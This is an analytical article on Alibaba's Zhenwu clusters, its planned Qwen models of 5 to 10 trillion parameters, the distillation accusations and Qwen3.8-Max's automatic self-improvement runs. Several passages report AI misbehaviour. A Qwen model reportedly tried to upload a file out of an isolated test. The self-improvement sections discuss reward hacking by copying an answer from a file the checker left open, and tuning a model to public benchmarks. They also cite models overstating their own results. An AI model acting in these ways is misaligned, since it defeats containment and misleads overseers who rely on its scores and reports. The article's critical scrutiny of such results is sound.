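Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips stopped 419 times in 54 days, according to 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*. That is about one interruption every three hours, or one every 5.6 years per chip. If chips fail independently, a cluster's average time between failures is the average for one chip divided by the number of chips. At Meta's rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop every half hour and a cluster of 500,000 every six minutes.

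T-Head has not published a failure rate for its chips, and Meta's rate dates from 2024 and covers all kinds of failure, including chips, cables and software. The Zhenwu rate could be several times higher or lower. Even at a tenth of Meta's rate, a full cluster would have a failure every hour.

Saving the work often is easier than restarting after a failure. A checkpoint of Qwen3.8-Max would fill roughly 29 terabytes at 12 bytes per parameter, and Alibaba says its newest storage system has a speed on the order of 100 terabytes per second, so in principle a save could take less than a second. To restart, the operator has to find the faulty part, replace it with a spare, reload the checkpoint and reconnect all the chips. If each failure stopped the whole cluster for six minutes, the cluster would be idle about half the time.

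A better approach is to let the other supernodes keep running when one fails. At Meta's failure rate, the cluster would have about 240 failures a day. If each put one supernode out of action for half an hour, about five of the 490 would be down at any moment, a loss of 1%. This works because every supernode has its own copy of the model, but the software has to detect the missing copy and leave it out of the averaging within seconds.

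HPN 8.0 Pro should remove some interruptions, since Alibaba says a job keeps running when an optical module or a link fails. Huawei puts the availability of its Ascend 960 supernode at 99.8%, but 500,000 chips would fill 122 of these supernodes, and if they failed independently, all 122 would be running at once only 78% of the time.

### Electric power

Alibaba has not published the V900's power draw, but a range of 600 to 1,500 watts per chip seems reasonable. Huawei's Atlas 350 card draws 600 watts. The AL64's compute module can draw up to 3,500 watts, according to 看点时报, which would allow 1,750 watts per chip if the module holds two chips or 875 if it holds four, with each share also covering the module's other components. The last column of the table adds an assumed 50% for ordinary processors, networking, cooling and losses in the power supply.

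| Power per V900 | 500,000 chips alone | Whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 600 watts | 300 megawatts | 450 megawatts |
| 1,000 watts | 500 megawatts | 750 megawatts |
| 1,500 watts | 750 megawatts | 1,125 megawatts |

One full cluster would thus take up 2% to 6% of the 20 gigawatts Alibaba wants by 2032.

The power supply also has to cope with sudden swings in demand, because thousands of chips in training finish calculating at the same moment, wait for data and then start again together. Sugon, a Chinese maker of supercomputers, faced this problem with the Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 cards in Zhengzhou. According to 宋 (2026), in *3500公里光缆、0.05毫米误差*, long power lines could have made the supply unstable or even crashed the machine, so the engineers stacked the electrical equipment in layers to keep it close to the computers. A V900 cluster would be five times the size, and its swings could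 reach hundreds of megawatts.

### Rival clusters

The Sugon 8000 shows how far Alibaba's figure exceeds anything built in China. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes it as the country's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 cards. Construction began in October 2023, and Sugon presented the machine in Shanghai in July 2026. It contains 68,000 optical cables totalling more than 3,500 kilometres. At the same ratio, 500,000 chips would need 340,000 cables.

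| System | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sugon 8000, Zhengzhou | 100,000 | built |
| Alibaba M890 clusters, Ulanqab and Zhongwei | up to 100,000 each | in service, installed number unpublished |
| Alibaba V900 cluster | up to 500,000 | design limit |
| Huawei Ascend 960 cluster | up to 512,000, or 1 million with another layout | design limit |

Huawei, like Alibaba, claims far higher limits than it has shown. Zhou and She's *From chips to systems* reports that Huawei's Atlas 950 supernode can in theory grow to 8,192 chips, but the one in Shanghai had 1,024 and performed 1 million trillion FP8 operations per second. Alibaba had also advertised a number larger than 500,000 before. In August 钟 reported that its earlier HPN 8.0 network supported 130,000 chips of mixed types in one cluster and could be extended to a million. Nobody has announced a million-chip Zhenwu cluster.

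The best outside estimate of what Chinese companies have actually installed concerns Huawei. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work per watt. Epoch AI did not attribute the gap to electricity, which is abundant in China.

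A full V900 cluster would narrow that gap considerably. At 900 to 1,800 trillion 16-bit operations per second per chip, the cluster could do as much arithmetic as 200,000 to 400,000 of Nvidia's B200s. But SpaceX already had about 1.4 gigawatts of AI computing in the middle of 2026, enough to run about 930,000 B200s at 1.5 kilowatts each. It wants more than 10 gigawatts in 2027.

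## The plan for a Qwen model of 5 to 10 trillion parameters

Training Qwen models two to four times the size of Qwen3.8-Max is the largest job Alibaba has announced for its future clusters. On 22 September, it announced that Qwen 4 was in training and that it expected the next series, Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5, to reach 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to Alibaba Cloud's press release. It gave no dates, active parameter counts or training data figures for the two later series.

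News reports differed on which models would be this large. *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters* (2026), a Reuters story in The Jakarta Post, describes one new model of this size. IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026), in Chinese, gives the range for Qwen 4.5, Qwen 5 and other later versions. That suggests several models of increasing size, but Alibaba has not given a size for either Qwen 4.5 or Qwen 5. A Qwen series usually includes small models too, so the range presumably applies only to the largest model in each.

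### Qwen 4 up to December 2026

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and released the model on 16 November, eight weeks after the conference, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). It has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as Qwen3.8-Max, so the planned increase to 5 to 10 trillion has not happened yet. The number of active parameters fell from 95 billion to 71 billion, according to 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026).

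The model has 328 billion N-gram parameters on top of the 2.4 trillion. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) compares them to a cache. An N-gram is a run of a few consecutive tokens, such as the name of a city. The model looks up a row of numbers stored for that run in a table, instead of working out layer by layer that the tokens belong together and what they refer to. A lookup takes almost no arithmetic, so these parameters take up memory but add little to the computation for each token. If Alibaba counts them towards the 5 to 10 trillion, part of the increase could require little extra computation.

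Two other changes reduce the computation needed for long texts. Ordinary attention, the step in which a token draws on earlier ones, compares each new token with everything before it, so the work grows with the length of the text. Qwen4-Max uses Gated DeltaNet, which reduces the hardware needed for long prompts, and QSA, which skips parts of the text that don't matter for the answer. Alibaba previewed the design in August in a smaller open model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026). IT168 reported that the new architecture cut training costs by nearly 90%. A small model is cheap to train for other reasons too, and only the savings from the architecture would carry over to a 10-trillion-parameter model.

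Alibaba said Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 from the American company Anthropic and Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot on coding. Stan reported that Alibaba's own charts were more mixed. On the coding test DeepSWE v1.1, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7, just above the 74.2 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 48.5, well below Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 at 67.2.

The clearest gain was in cost. On Work360, Alibaba's internal test of office and professional tasks, the average cost per task fell 62%, from $4.43 to $1.67. According to Deutscher, the model also used up to 35% fewer tokens than Qwen3.8-Max on an internal test of this kind. Since it also has a quarter fewer active parameters, that would roughly halve the computation per task. Lower prices per token may account for the rest of the drop in cost.

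Alibaba also changed the training data for safety reasons. It kept material on finding and fixing software flaws, removed material meant to improve attack skills, and added training against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Earlier Qwen models had come under scrutiny. According to Stan, the Canadian AI company Cohere said in October that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment.

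Three days after the release, Eddie Wu told analysts that Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips. Neither TechNode nor Global Times names the model. Qwen4-Max was already out, so Wu may have meant Qwen 4.5, in which case Alibaba may already be training the first of the very large models. But he may have meant one of the smaller Qwen 4 models that Alibaba had yet to release. Wu added that the pace of new models would become "more controllable" as Alibaba expands its computing capacity in 2027 and 2028, which suggests that a chip shortage is now holding back new models.

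### How a mixture of experts works

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token uses all of those parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

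The router multiplies the token's row of numbers by its own small table to get one score per expert. Suppose a layer has 256 experts and uses 8 for each token. The software keeps the 8 highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to 1. It then runs the token through those 8 experts and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight. In this example, about 3% of the experts are used for each token. About 3% of Qwen4-Max's 2.4 trillion parameters are also active, though Alibaba may use different numbers of experts.

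Training has to spread tokens evenly among the experts. Otherwise the router tends to send most tokens to the same few, which then learn the most and attract still more. Developers therefore add a penalty for uneven loads. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Max* (2025), Alibaba's post on its September 2025 flagship, cites research on how to calculate this penalty. That research found that balancing the load within each small group of texts stops experts from specialising, because even a group containing only computer code has to use all of them. Balancing the load over a much larger batch lets some experts handle mostly code.

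If Alibaba doubled the number of experts but still used 8 per token, the total number of parameters would nearly double and the arithmetic per token would hardly change. Alibaba could build a 10-trillion-parameter model with the 71 billion active parameters it uses now, or with several times as many. The two models would differ greatly in how much they cost to run and probably in what they could do.

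The amount of training text also matters. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a dense model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as its earlier model Gopher. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on more than four times as much text, using about the same amount of computation, and it did better than Gopher on nearly every test.

### How much computing the training would take

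For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule of about six operations per parameter per token counts only the active parameters:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Suppose the largest planned model has 10 trillion parameters, of which 4%, or 400 billion, are active, the same share as in Qwen3.8-Max. Suppose Alibaba trains it on 100 trillion tokens, almost three times the 36 trillion it used for Qwen3-Max. Training would need 6 × 400 billion × 100 trillion operations, or 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If 100,000 chips each sustained 400 trillion operations per second, they would finish in about 70 days.

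The table varies these assumptions but keeps the number of chips at 100,000. Alibaba has not published the number of training tokens for Qwen4-Max, so the Qwen4-Max row uses the figure for Qwen3-Max.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max, 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | 36 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4 days |
| 5 trillion, 3% active | 150 billion | 50 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 13 days |
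| 10 trillion, as many active as Qwen4-Max | 71 billion | 100 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | 12 days |
| 10 trillion, 4% active | 400 billion | 100 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 69 days |

One of the 10-trillion-parameter models takes slightly less computing than the 5-trillion-parameter model, and less than a fifth as much as the other 10-trillion-parameter model. Even the run that needs the most computing would not set a record, since Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took twice as much, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

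The V900 could plausibly run at 400 trillion operations per second, which is 40% of a peak of 1,000 trillion. Mixture-of-experts models often reach a smaller share of the peak because the chips spend time sending tokens to experts on other chips. At 20%, the longest run would take about 140 days. The estimate also leaves out post-training, in which developers turn a model that predicts text into one that carries out tasks. Post-training can add a lot to the total because the model has to write many long attempts and learn from them.

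Alibaba could start training on the M890 without waiting for the V900. If each M890 has a peak of 600 trillion 16-bit operations per second and sustains 40% of that, 100,000 chips would finish the largest run in about 116 days. If the 600 trillion figure assumes sparsity, the run would take twice as long. Training on M890s would be slow but possible, provided Alibaba can spare that many chips from paying customers.

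Training text may be harder to find than chips. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error. Training on 100 trillion tokens would require about a third of that stock, or a lot of repeated or machine-written text.

### How much memory the model would need

A 10-trillion-parameter model takes up 5.3 terabytes in MXFP4. It would fit on 25 V900s, but that would leave only about 88 gigabytes in total for the text of users' conversations. A server with 64 V900s would have 8.5 terabytes left over.

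Training needs far more memory than running the model. A common method keeps about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the copy used in the multiplications, two for the gradient, four for a more precise master copy, and eight for two running averages that smooth out the adjustments.

| Model size | To run in MXFP4 | To run in MXFP8 | To train, at 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 2.7 TB, 13 V900s | 5.2 TB, 24 V900s | 80 TB, 371 V900s |
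| 10 trillion | 5.3 TB, 25 V900s | 10.3 TB, 48 V900s | 160 TB, 741 V900s |

The largest model would therefore fit in the memory of one supernode of 1,024 V900s during training. The supernode has 221 terabytes, which would leave about 60 for intermediate results. With M890s, one copy would fill 18 groups of 64 chips, and only chips within the same group have full-speed links. Engineers could give each group a few of the model's layers and pass only the results between groups, but some chips would then sit idle waiting their turn. For this model, the V900's bigger supernode may be as useful as its extra speed.

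Running the model would also cost more. With 400 billion active parameters, each token would take 800 billion operations, compared with 142 billion for Qwen4-Max. Alibaba charges $4.50 per million tokens of output for Qwen4-Max. Because the larger model would need more than five times as many operations per token, Alibaba would have to raise the price, accept a lower margin or save money elsewhere.

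### Whether size still pays

Research on mixture-of-experts models mostly supports making them larger, with diminishing returns. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, it reported an experiment that increased the total number of experts while keeping the number used per token fixed. A model with 48 times as many experts as each token used needed 41% less computation to reach a given accuracy at predicting text than one with 8 times as many, but only 13% less than one with 32 times as many. Adding experts alone therefore looks like a poor way to get from 2.4 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, and Alibaba will probably raise the number of active parameters too.

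*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), by researchers at Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones grows with the amount of computing. In its main test, a model with 0.85 billion active parameters matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters while using less than a seventh of the computing. The models tested were hundreds of times smaller than a 10-trillion-parameter model, so we don't know whether the trend continues at that size.

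Lookup tables like those in Qwen4-Max are another way to add parameters. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University kept a model's size and computation fixed and moved some of its parameters from experts to an N-gram table. The model did best when the table took about a fifth to a quarter of the parameters that the experts would otherwise have had. N-gram tables hold 12% of all parameters in Qwen4-Max, so Alibaba may have room to add more. The researchers also kept a large table in the host computer's ordinary memory with little loss of speed, which would suit a company that can't easily get more HBM.

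The evidence against needing a larger model comes mainly from gains in post-training. On 17 November Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, released GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and said its coding ability had improved by 50%, mainly through post-training, Global Times reported. Alibaba has had similar results. A chart in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* shows the model's score rising from 0.474 to a peak of 0.725 during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked. Qwen4-Max has no more parameters than its predecessor, excluding the N-gram table, but scores more than 10% higher on Work360.

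These gains show that developers can improve a model without enlarging it, but a larger base model might have gained more. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tested this more directly. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere gave two models of different sizes the same kind of reinforcement learning. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's final result using a sixth as much computing, and kept improving. Post-training may therefore be a reason to want a larger base model.

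The sizes of rival models are weak evidence for or against building a larger Qwen model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the largest open model when it came out in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Feng, 2026, *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic’s Fable 5*). That is about 17% more than Qwen4-Max without its N-gram table, and almost the same as Qwen4-Max with it. If K3.1 is the same size as K3, size can hardly explain its lead of almost 19 points over Qwen4-Max on Terminal-Bench. Baidu's new Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview has 280 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active, and Tencent's Hy4 flash has 224 billion, 12 billion of them active. Both are built to be cheap, so they aren't evidence that the companies have given up on large models.

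A 10-trillion-parameter model would probably be better than a 2.4-trillion-parameter one trained with equal care, but not four times better. It would be hard to justify using it for everyday questions, which already lose money for Alibaba's laboratories and applications. It makes more sense for difficult tasks that customers pay well for, as a step towards Wu's aim of superintelligence, and as a source of training data for Alibaba's smaller models.

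### How Qwen3.8-Max did in independent tests

Alibaba offered no outside evidence for its first claims about Qwen3.8-Max, which it now wants to follow with a larger model. In July it called the preview version "second only" to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Feng reported. Two days later it still hadn't published detailed benchmark results, according to TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). When the model launched in August, it matched the best Western models in internal tests, The Decoder reported.

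The best outside measure is the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. Qwen3.8-Max first scored 40. An updated version, which Alibaba says the model helped to train, scored 45. IT168 said this placed it in the same leading group as the top Claude and GPT models. IT168 also reported that, after release, it ranked first in Artificial Analysis's ranking for agents and in CodeArena's ranking for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see).

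Leading a ranking for agents is a strong result that matters for Alibaba's business, but it doesn't make Qwen3.8-Max the best model overall, or even the best open one. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, written soon after the weights came out, named Kimi K3 the best open model. The rise from 40 to 45 within about seven weeks suggests that such positions change quickly, and that much of a score depends on training after the model's size is fixed.

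### Which models Alibaba gives away

Alibaba kept its top models closed from late 2025 up to and including Qwen3.7-Max, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. It did release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max within a week of launch, but in a text-only version. The full model also takes images.

Alibaba went back to closed weights with Qwen4-Max. It plans to release the small and medium Qwen 4 models one after another, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. If it follows the same pattern, the largest Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 models will also have closed weights, though Alibaba hasn't announced a policy for either generation.

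Whether Alibaba makes the model available for download affects how far outsiders can check the plan. Anyone who downloads a model can count its total and active parameters, but outsiders would have to rely on Alibaba's word for the size of a closed 10-trillion-parameter model. Keeping it closed would mainly affect other cloud companies and researchers. Most users would lose little in practice, since a file of more than 5 terabytes needs dozens of expensive chips to run.

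### The distillation accusations

In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another. The method is common and uncontroversial when the same developer owns both models. A company can also collect answers from a rival's model through its public service, ideally with the reasoning behind them, and train its own model to give similar ones. American developers forbid this in their terms of use.

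In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fortune (2026). In June, in a letter seen by Reuters, it accused Alibaba of the largest known campaign of this kind against it, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026).

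The US government took up the accusation in September. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name Alibaba among six Chinese companies and accuse it of using distillation to improve its Qwen models. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They say the companies hid their requests by spreading them over several cloud providers and going through resellers known as "transfer stations".

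Chinese replies have mostly addressed Anthropic's motive. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that Anthropic was trying to kick away the ladder and that the whole industry uses distillation. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions when the article appeared. A Fudan University commentary (2026) on a White House memo about distillation noted that Anthropic had made distillation a national security issue and used it to argue for export controls on chips.

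Anthropic does have an interest in the accusation, since it competes with Alibaba. But Tian's point about common practice doesn't answer the accusation, because the American agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful in general. They object to the false accounts, the evasion and the breach of terms. Neither side has published the evidence needed to judge, such as the account records or Alibaba's training data. The dates would fit the post-training of Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba previewed in July, but that doesn't prove Alibaba used Claude's answers for that model.

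If the 29 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they came to 58 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would be under 1%. That is far too little to replace the first stage of training, which uses most of the text, but plenty for post-training, where a few billion tokens of good examples can change how well a model writes code or uses tools. Distillation could therefore help Alibaba raise the scores of a 10-trillion-parameter model, but it would save little of the computing needed for the first stage.

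## Qwen3.8-Max's experiments in improving itself

A developer can also get post-training material from its own model rather than a rival's. At the September conference, Alibaba reported that Qwen3.8-Max had spent more than a month improving its own training and that the model had separately designed part of a chip. In its press release, Alibaba Cloud calls this progress in recursive self-improvement, the repeated use of an AI model to improve itself or build its successor. The release has one short paragraph on each experiment and does not give the computing power used, the results of individual cycles or the controls on the model.

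### A month of automatic training

The training runs covered pipeline design, data validation, repeated experiments and error diagnosis, and the model completed 33 cycles. 李 (2026) reports zero human participation in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*. *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* covers a speech in which Eddie Wu more cautiously said there was little human involvement. People must at least have set the goal, supplied the chips and decided to release the result, so "zero" probably means nobody stepped in during the run.

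Thirty-three cycles in just over a month is one about every 22 hours. Alibaba has not described a single cycle, but the parts it named match the routine of a post-training team. For a model that is weak at spreadsheet work, a cycle might go like this:

1. The model attempts several hundred spreadsheet tasks, reads the logs of its failures and finds that it often overlooks hidden columns.
2. It writes a program that generates thousands of new tasks with hidden columns, each with an answer that software can check.
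3. It validates this data by removing duplicates, tasks with wrong answers and tasks too similar to the ones in the final test.
4. It trains one copy of itself with the new tasks and another without them, keeping everything else the same.
5. It tests both copies on tasks that neither has seen.
6. It looks for errors. A lower score may come from a bad training setting, and a higher one from a trick, such as copying the answer from a file the checker left open.
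7. It keeps or drops the change and starts again with the next weakness.

A day is enough time for this. Training Qwen3.8-Max's 95 billion active parameters on a billion tokens takes about 5.7 × 10²⁰ operations. Running at 40% of their estimated peak speed, 1,000 M890 chips could do that in 40 minutes. Generating and checking the attempts would take most of the remaining time. 李 described the 33 iterations as "effective", so Alibaba may have left failed ones out of the count.

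The dates leave the run's starting point unclear. TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026) reports that Alibaba released the updated model on 2 September, with post-training for coding and office-type tasks. Blanco (2026), in *Qwen de Alibaba se entrenó solo 33 veces sin humanos*, ties the score of 45 to that version. Qwen3.8-Max had launched 30 days before that update. The run lasted more than a month, so it must have either begun before the launch, perhaps on an unfinished model, or continued after the update, in which case its last cycles did not contribute to the score.

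According to 李, the five-point gain came from self-improvement, post-training and other techniques together, so some of it may be the work of Alibaba's engineers rather than the automatic runs.

### What five points mean

Artificial Analysis combines the results of many tests into one weighted average. In its version 4.3, from September, the weights were as follows.

| Category | Weight | Share of the total with private questions or answers | What the tests involve |
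|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 30% | 20% | office projects, professional tasks, work across several business programs |
| Coding | 20% | none | tasks in a computer terminal, scientific programming |
| General | 30% | 15% | factual knowledge, not inventing answers, long documents |
| Scientific reasoning | 20% | 10% | expert exam questions, research-level physics |

A five-point gain could mean five more points on every test, or 50 more on a single test with a weight of 10%, but Alibaba gave no breakdown. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53 on this version, so the update cut Alibaba's gap to them from 13 points to 8. IT168 therefore seems generous in placing the updated model in the leading group. But according to 李, it had overtaken every other Chinese model, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which is a solid result for a month's work.

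Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Qwen3.8-Max scored 56 at its launch in August, ten points more than Qwen3.7-Max, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives 58, probably because Artificial Analysis had changed the software that grades answers. In September the company introduced harder tests, and the model's open-weights version scored 40. The updated model scores 34 on the version of the index in use in early December, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*.

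Chance is unlikely to explain a five-point gain. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the change of grader in August moved most models by less than a point and none by more than 2.7. A more serious possibility is that the gain comes partly from comparing two different versions of the model. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* confirms that the 40 in the September results belongs to the open-weights version, which handles only text, whereas the updated model also accepts images. One test in the index, on long PDF documents, has a weight of 10% and provides pictures of the pages to models that can use them. If Alibaba started from the open-weights score, and seeing the pages is worth 20 points on that test, then two of the five points come from image input rather than better training.

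### Other explanations for the gain

An automatic loop that keeps whatever raises a benchmark score can tune a model to that benchmark without anyone intending it, because it will find changes that help only on that test. Artificial Analysis (2026) added private tests in September to prevent gaming, but tests with public questions still made up 55% of the index. If the index's whole gain came from those tests, their scores rose by about nine points on average. The coding tests are the most vulnerable to this, since all of them are public and Alibaba post-trained the update for coding.

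Some evidence comes from outside the index. Alibaba said the model's CodeArena score for front-end coding rose by 22 points to 1,691, moving it from fourth place to first, according to TechNode. The improvement is real but small. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 22-point gain means that judges would prefer the new version's work to the old one's about 53 times in 100.

A better check would be to run both versions on the tests that Artificial Analysis introduced in October, after the update was finished. Artificial Analysis lists a score for the updated model but not for the open-weights version.

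Post-training can also raise a score by making the model work longer. The Decoder reported in August that Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task on one test of professional tasks, while Qwen3.7-Max took 14. The updated version needs 43 minutes per task on the current index, compared with a median of about 12 for models of similar price, and writes more than twice as many tokens, which customers pay for. It is unknown how much longer the updated version works than the August version.

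Alibaba did not compare the automatic runs with human engineers either. Crediting the loop with the gain would require knowing what a post-training team could have achieved in the same month on the same chips, or what a fixed recipe would have achieved with no model in charge. Self-improvement loops can compare poorly with simpler methods. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study, RSI Tax, in which simple baselines needed about two-thirds fewer tokens and checking the results took 75% to 94% of the cost of self-improvement.

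### The chip-design experiment

In the other experiment, Qwen3.8-Max worked for more than 60 hours on bus modules, the circuits that carry data between the parts of a chip. According to 李, it did the whole design from one real specification, writing the circuit's code, testing it against the specification and using design software to turn it into a layout. The software reports each layout's area and whether signals arrive in time, so the model could try a change and keep it if the area fell and the timing still held. It called such tools more than 10,000 times, or about once every 20 seconds. A complete layout run usually takes far longer, so most of the calls must have been quick checks, or many must have run at once.

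Alibaba Cloud reported that the model cut the area by 42% without loss of performance, but did not mention power or say which design it used for comparison. The result would be remarkable if the starting point was a module that T-Head's engineers had finished for production, but if it was the model's own first working version, the figure mainly reflects how wasteful that version was. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's best reported gain in chip design was about 14%, on a measure that combines power, performance and area. The two figures concern different circuits, but the gap is a reason to suspect that Alibaba started from a design that was easy to improve.

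Shrinking these modules by 42% would have a modest effect on a whole chip. If they took up 5% of its area, the reduction would save about 2% of the total. Alibaba described the modules as "production-grade" but did not say that any chip would contain them.

Alibaba reported only its own task, and the experiment would be easier to judge on one that other models had also tried. *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind, which covers the steps from circuit code to finished layout and requires the agent to operate the design tools.

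李 describes another result that the press release leaves out. Qwen3.8-Max adapted the software for running a new Qwen3.8-Flash model to a T-Head chip it had not encountered before. This increased the number of tokens produced per second by 96%, which nearly halves the number of chips needed for the same work. As with the kernel that Qwen3.7-Max sped up tenfold in May, the size of the gain depends on how good the software was before.

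### How recursive the improvement was

"Self-improvement" covers at least three things, and the evidence for them differs a lot:

- Better post-training of a fixed base model. The expensive first stage of training stays as it is, and the AI improves what comes after it.
- A model that trains its successor. The AI does most of the work of building a new model, including its design and first-stage training.
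- A process that speeds itself up. Each improved model makes the next improvement larger, faster or cheaper than the last.

Alibaba's results are evidence of better post-training, with Qwen3.8-Max doing a large part of the work. The update is a new snapshot of the August model, so it is a successor only in a narrow sense. Alibaba did not report that Qwen3.8-Max had any part in the first-stage training of Qwen 4.

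The published results don't show a process that speeds itself up. It is also unclear whether the loop was recursive, which Huxiu says requires that improvements carry over to later rounds and that the improved system help make the next ones. Alibaba did not say whether each improved model ran the following cycle. If the August model ran all 33 cycles, the experiment automated a post-training team's work, but the improved models played no part in making further improvements.

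The most useful missing figure is the gain from each cycle. The table shows three ways the 33 cycles could have produced the five-point gain, and how much another 33 would add if each pattern continued.

| Each cycle's gain, compared with the one before | First cycle | Last cycle | Another 33 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% smaller | 0.31 points | 0.06 points | 0.9 points |
| the same | 0.15 points | 0.15 points | 5 points |
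| 5% larger | 0.06 points | 0.30 points | 25 points |

All three start at 40 and end at 45. Gains usually shrink as post-training goes on, because a team fixes the easiest weaknesses first. I would guess they shrank here too, if Alibaba's silence about the individual cycles is any evidence.

The 96% gain in speed could make the model's later experiments faster. If generating attempts takes 80% of a cycle, producing tokens 96% faster would shorten the cycle by about 39%, and the model could run more experiments in the same time. But Alibaba reported that gain for a smaller model on one chip, and did not report using it in the training loop. Chip improvements would take much longer to speed up the experiments, since a new design takes a year or more to reach a data centre.

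Other groups have published more about their rounds of self-improvement. Huxiu reports that in an experiment called Self-Rewriting, a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own parameters and improved for eight rounds in a row, gaining 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems, while smaller models gained nothing or got worse. AIDE², a research agent that rewrites its own program, found seven successive improvements in eight days without supervision, and its later versions also did better on unfamiliar tasks. But Datawhale's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) found no public evidence that an improved system was better at making the next improvement.

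### Evidence from other laboratories

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, a harder task than the one Alibaba described. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Alibaba's loop could succeed without inventing a method, by repeatedly applying known ones to new data. Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results, which is a concern for Alibaba's loop because the model diagnoses its own experiments.

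Anthropic has reported a faster change. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, then assessed Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months and considered the risk of even faster progress significant. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. Alibaba's experiments have had no comparable outside review.

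Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote more than 75% of Google's production code, though only 11.9% of code changes went through with little human interaction, Huxiu reported. But in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

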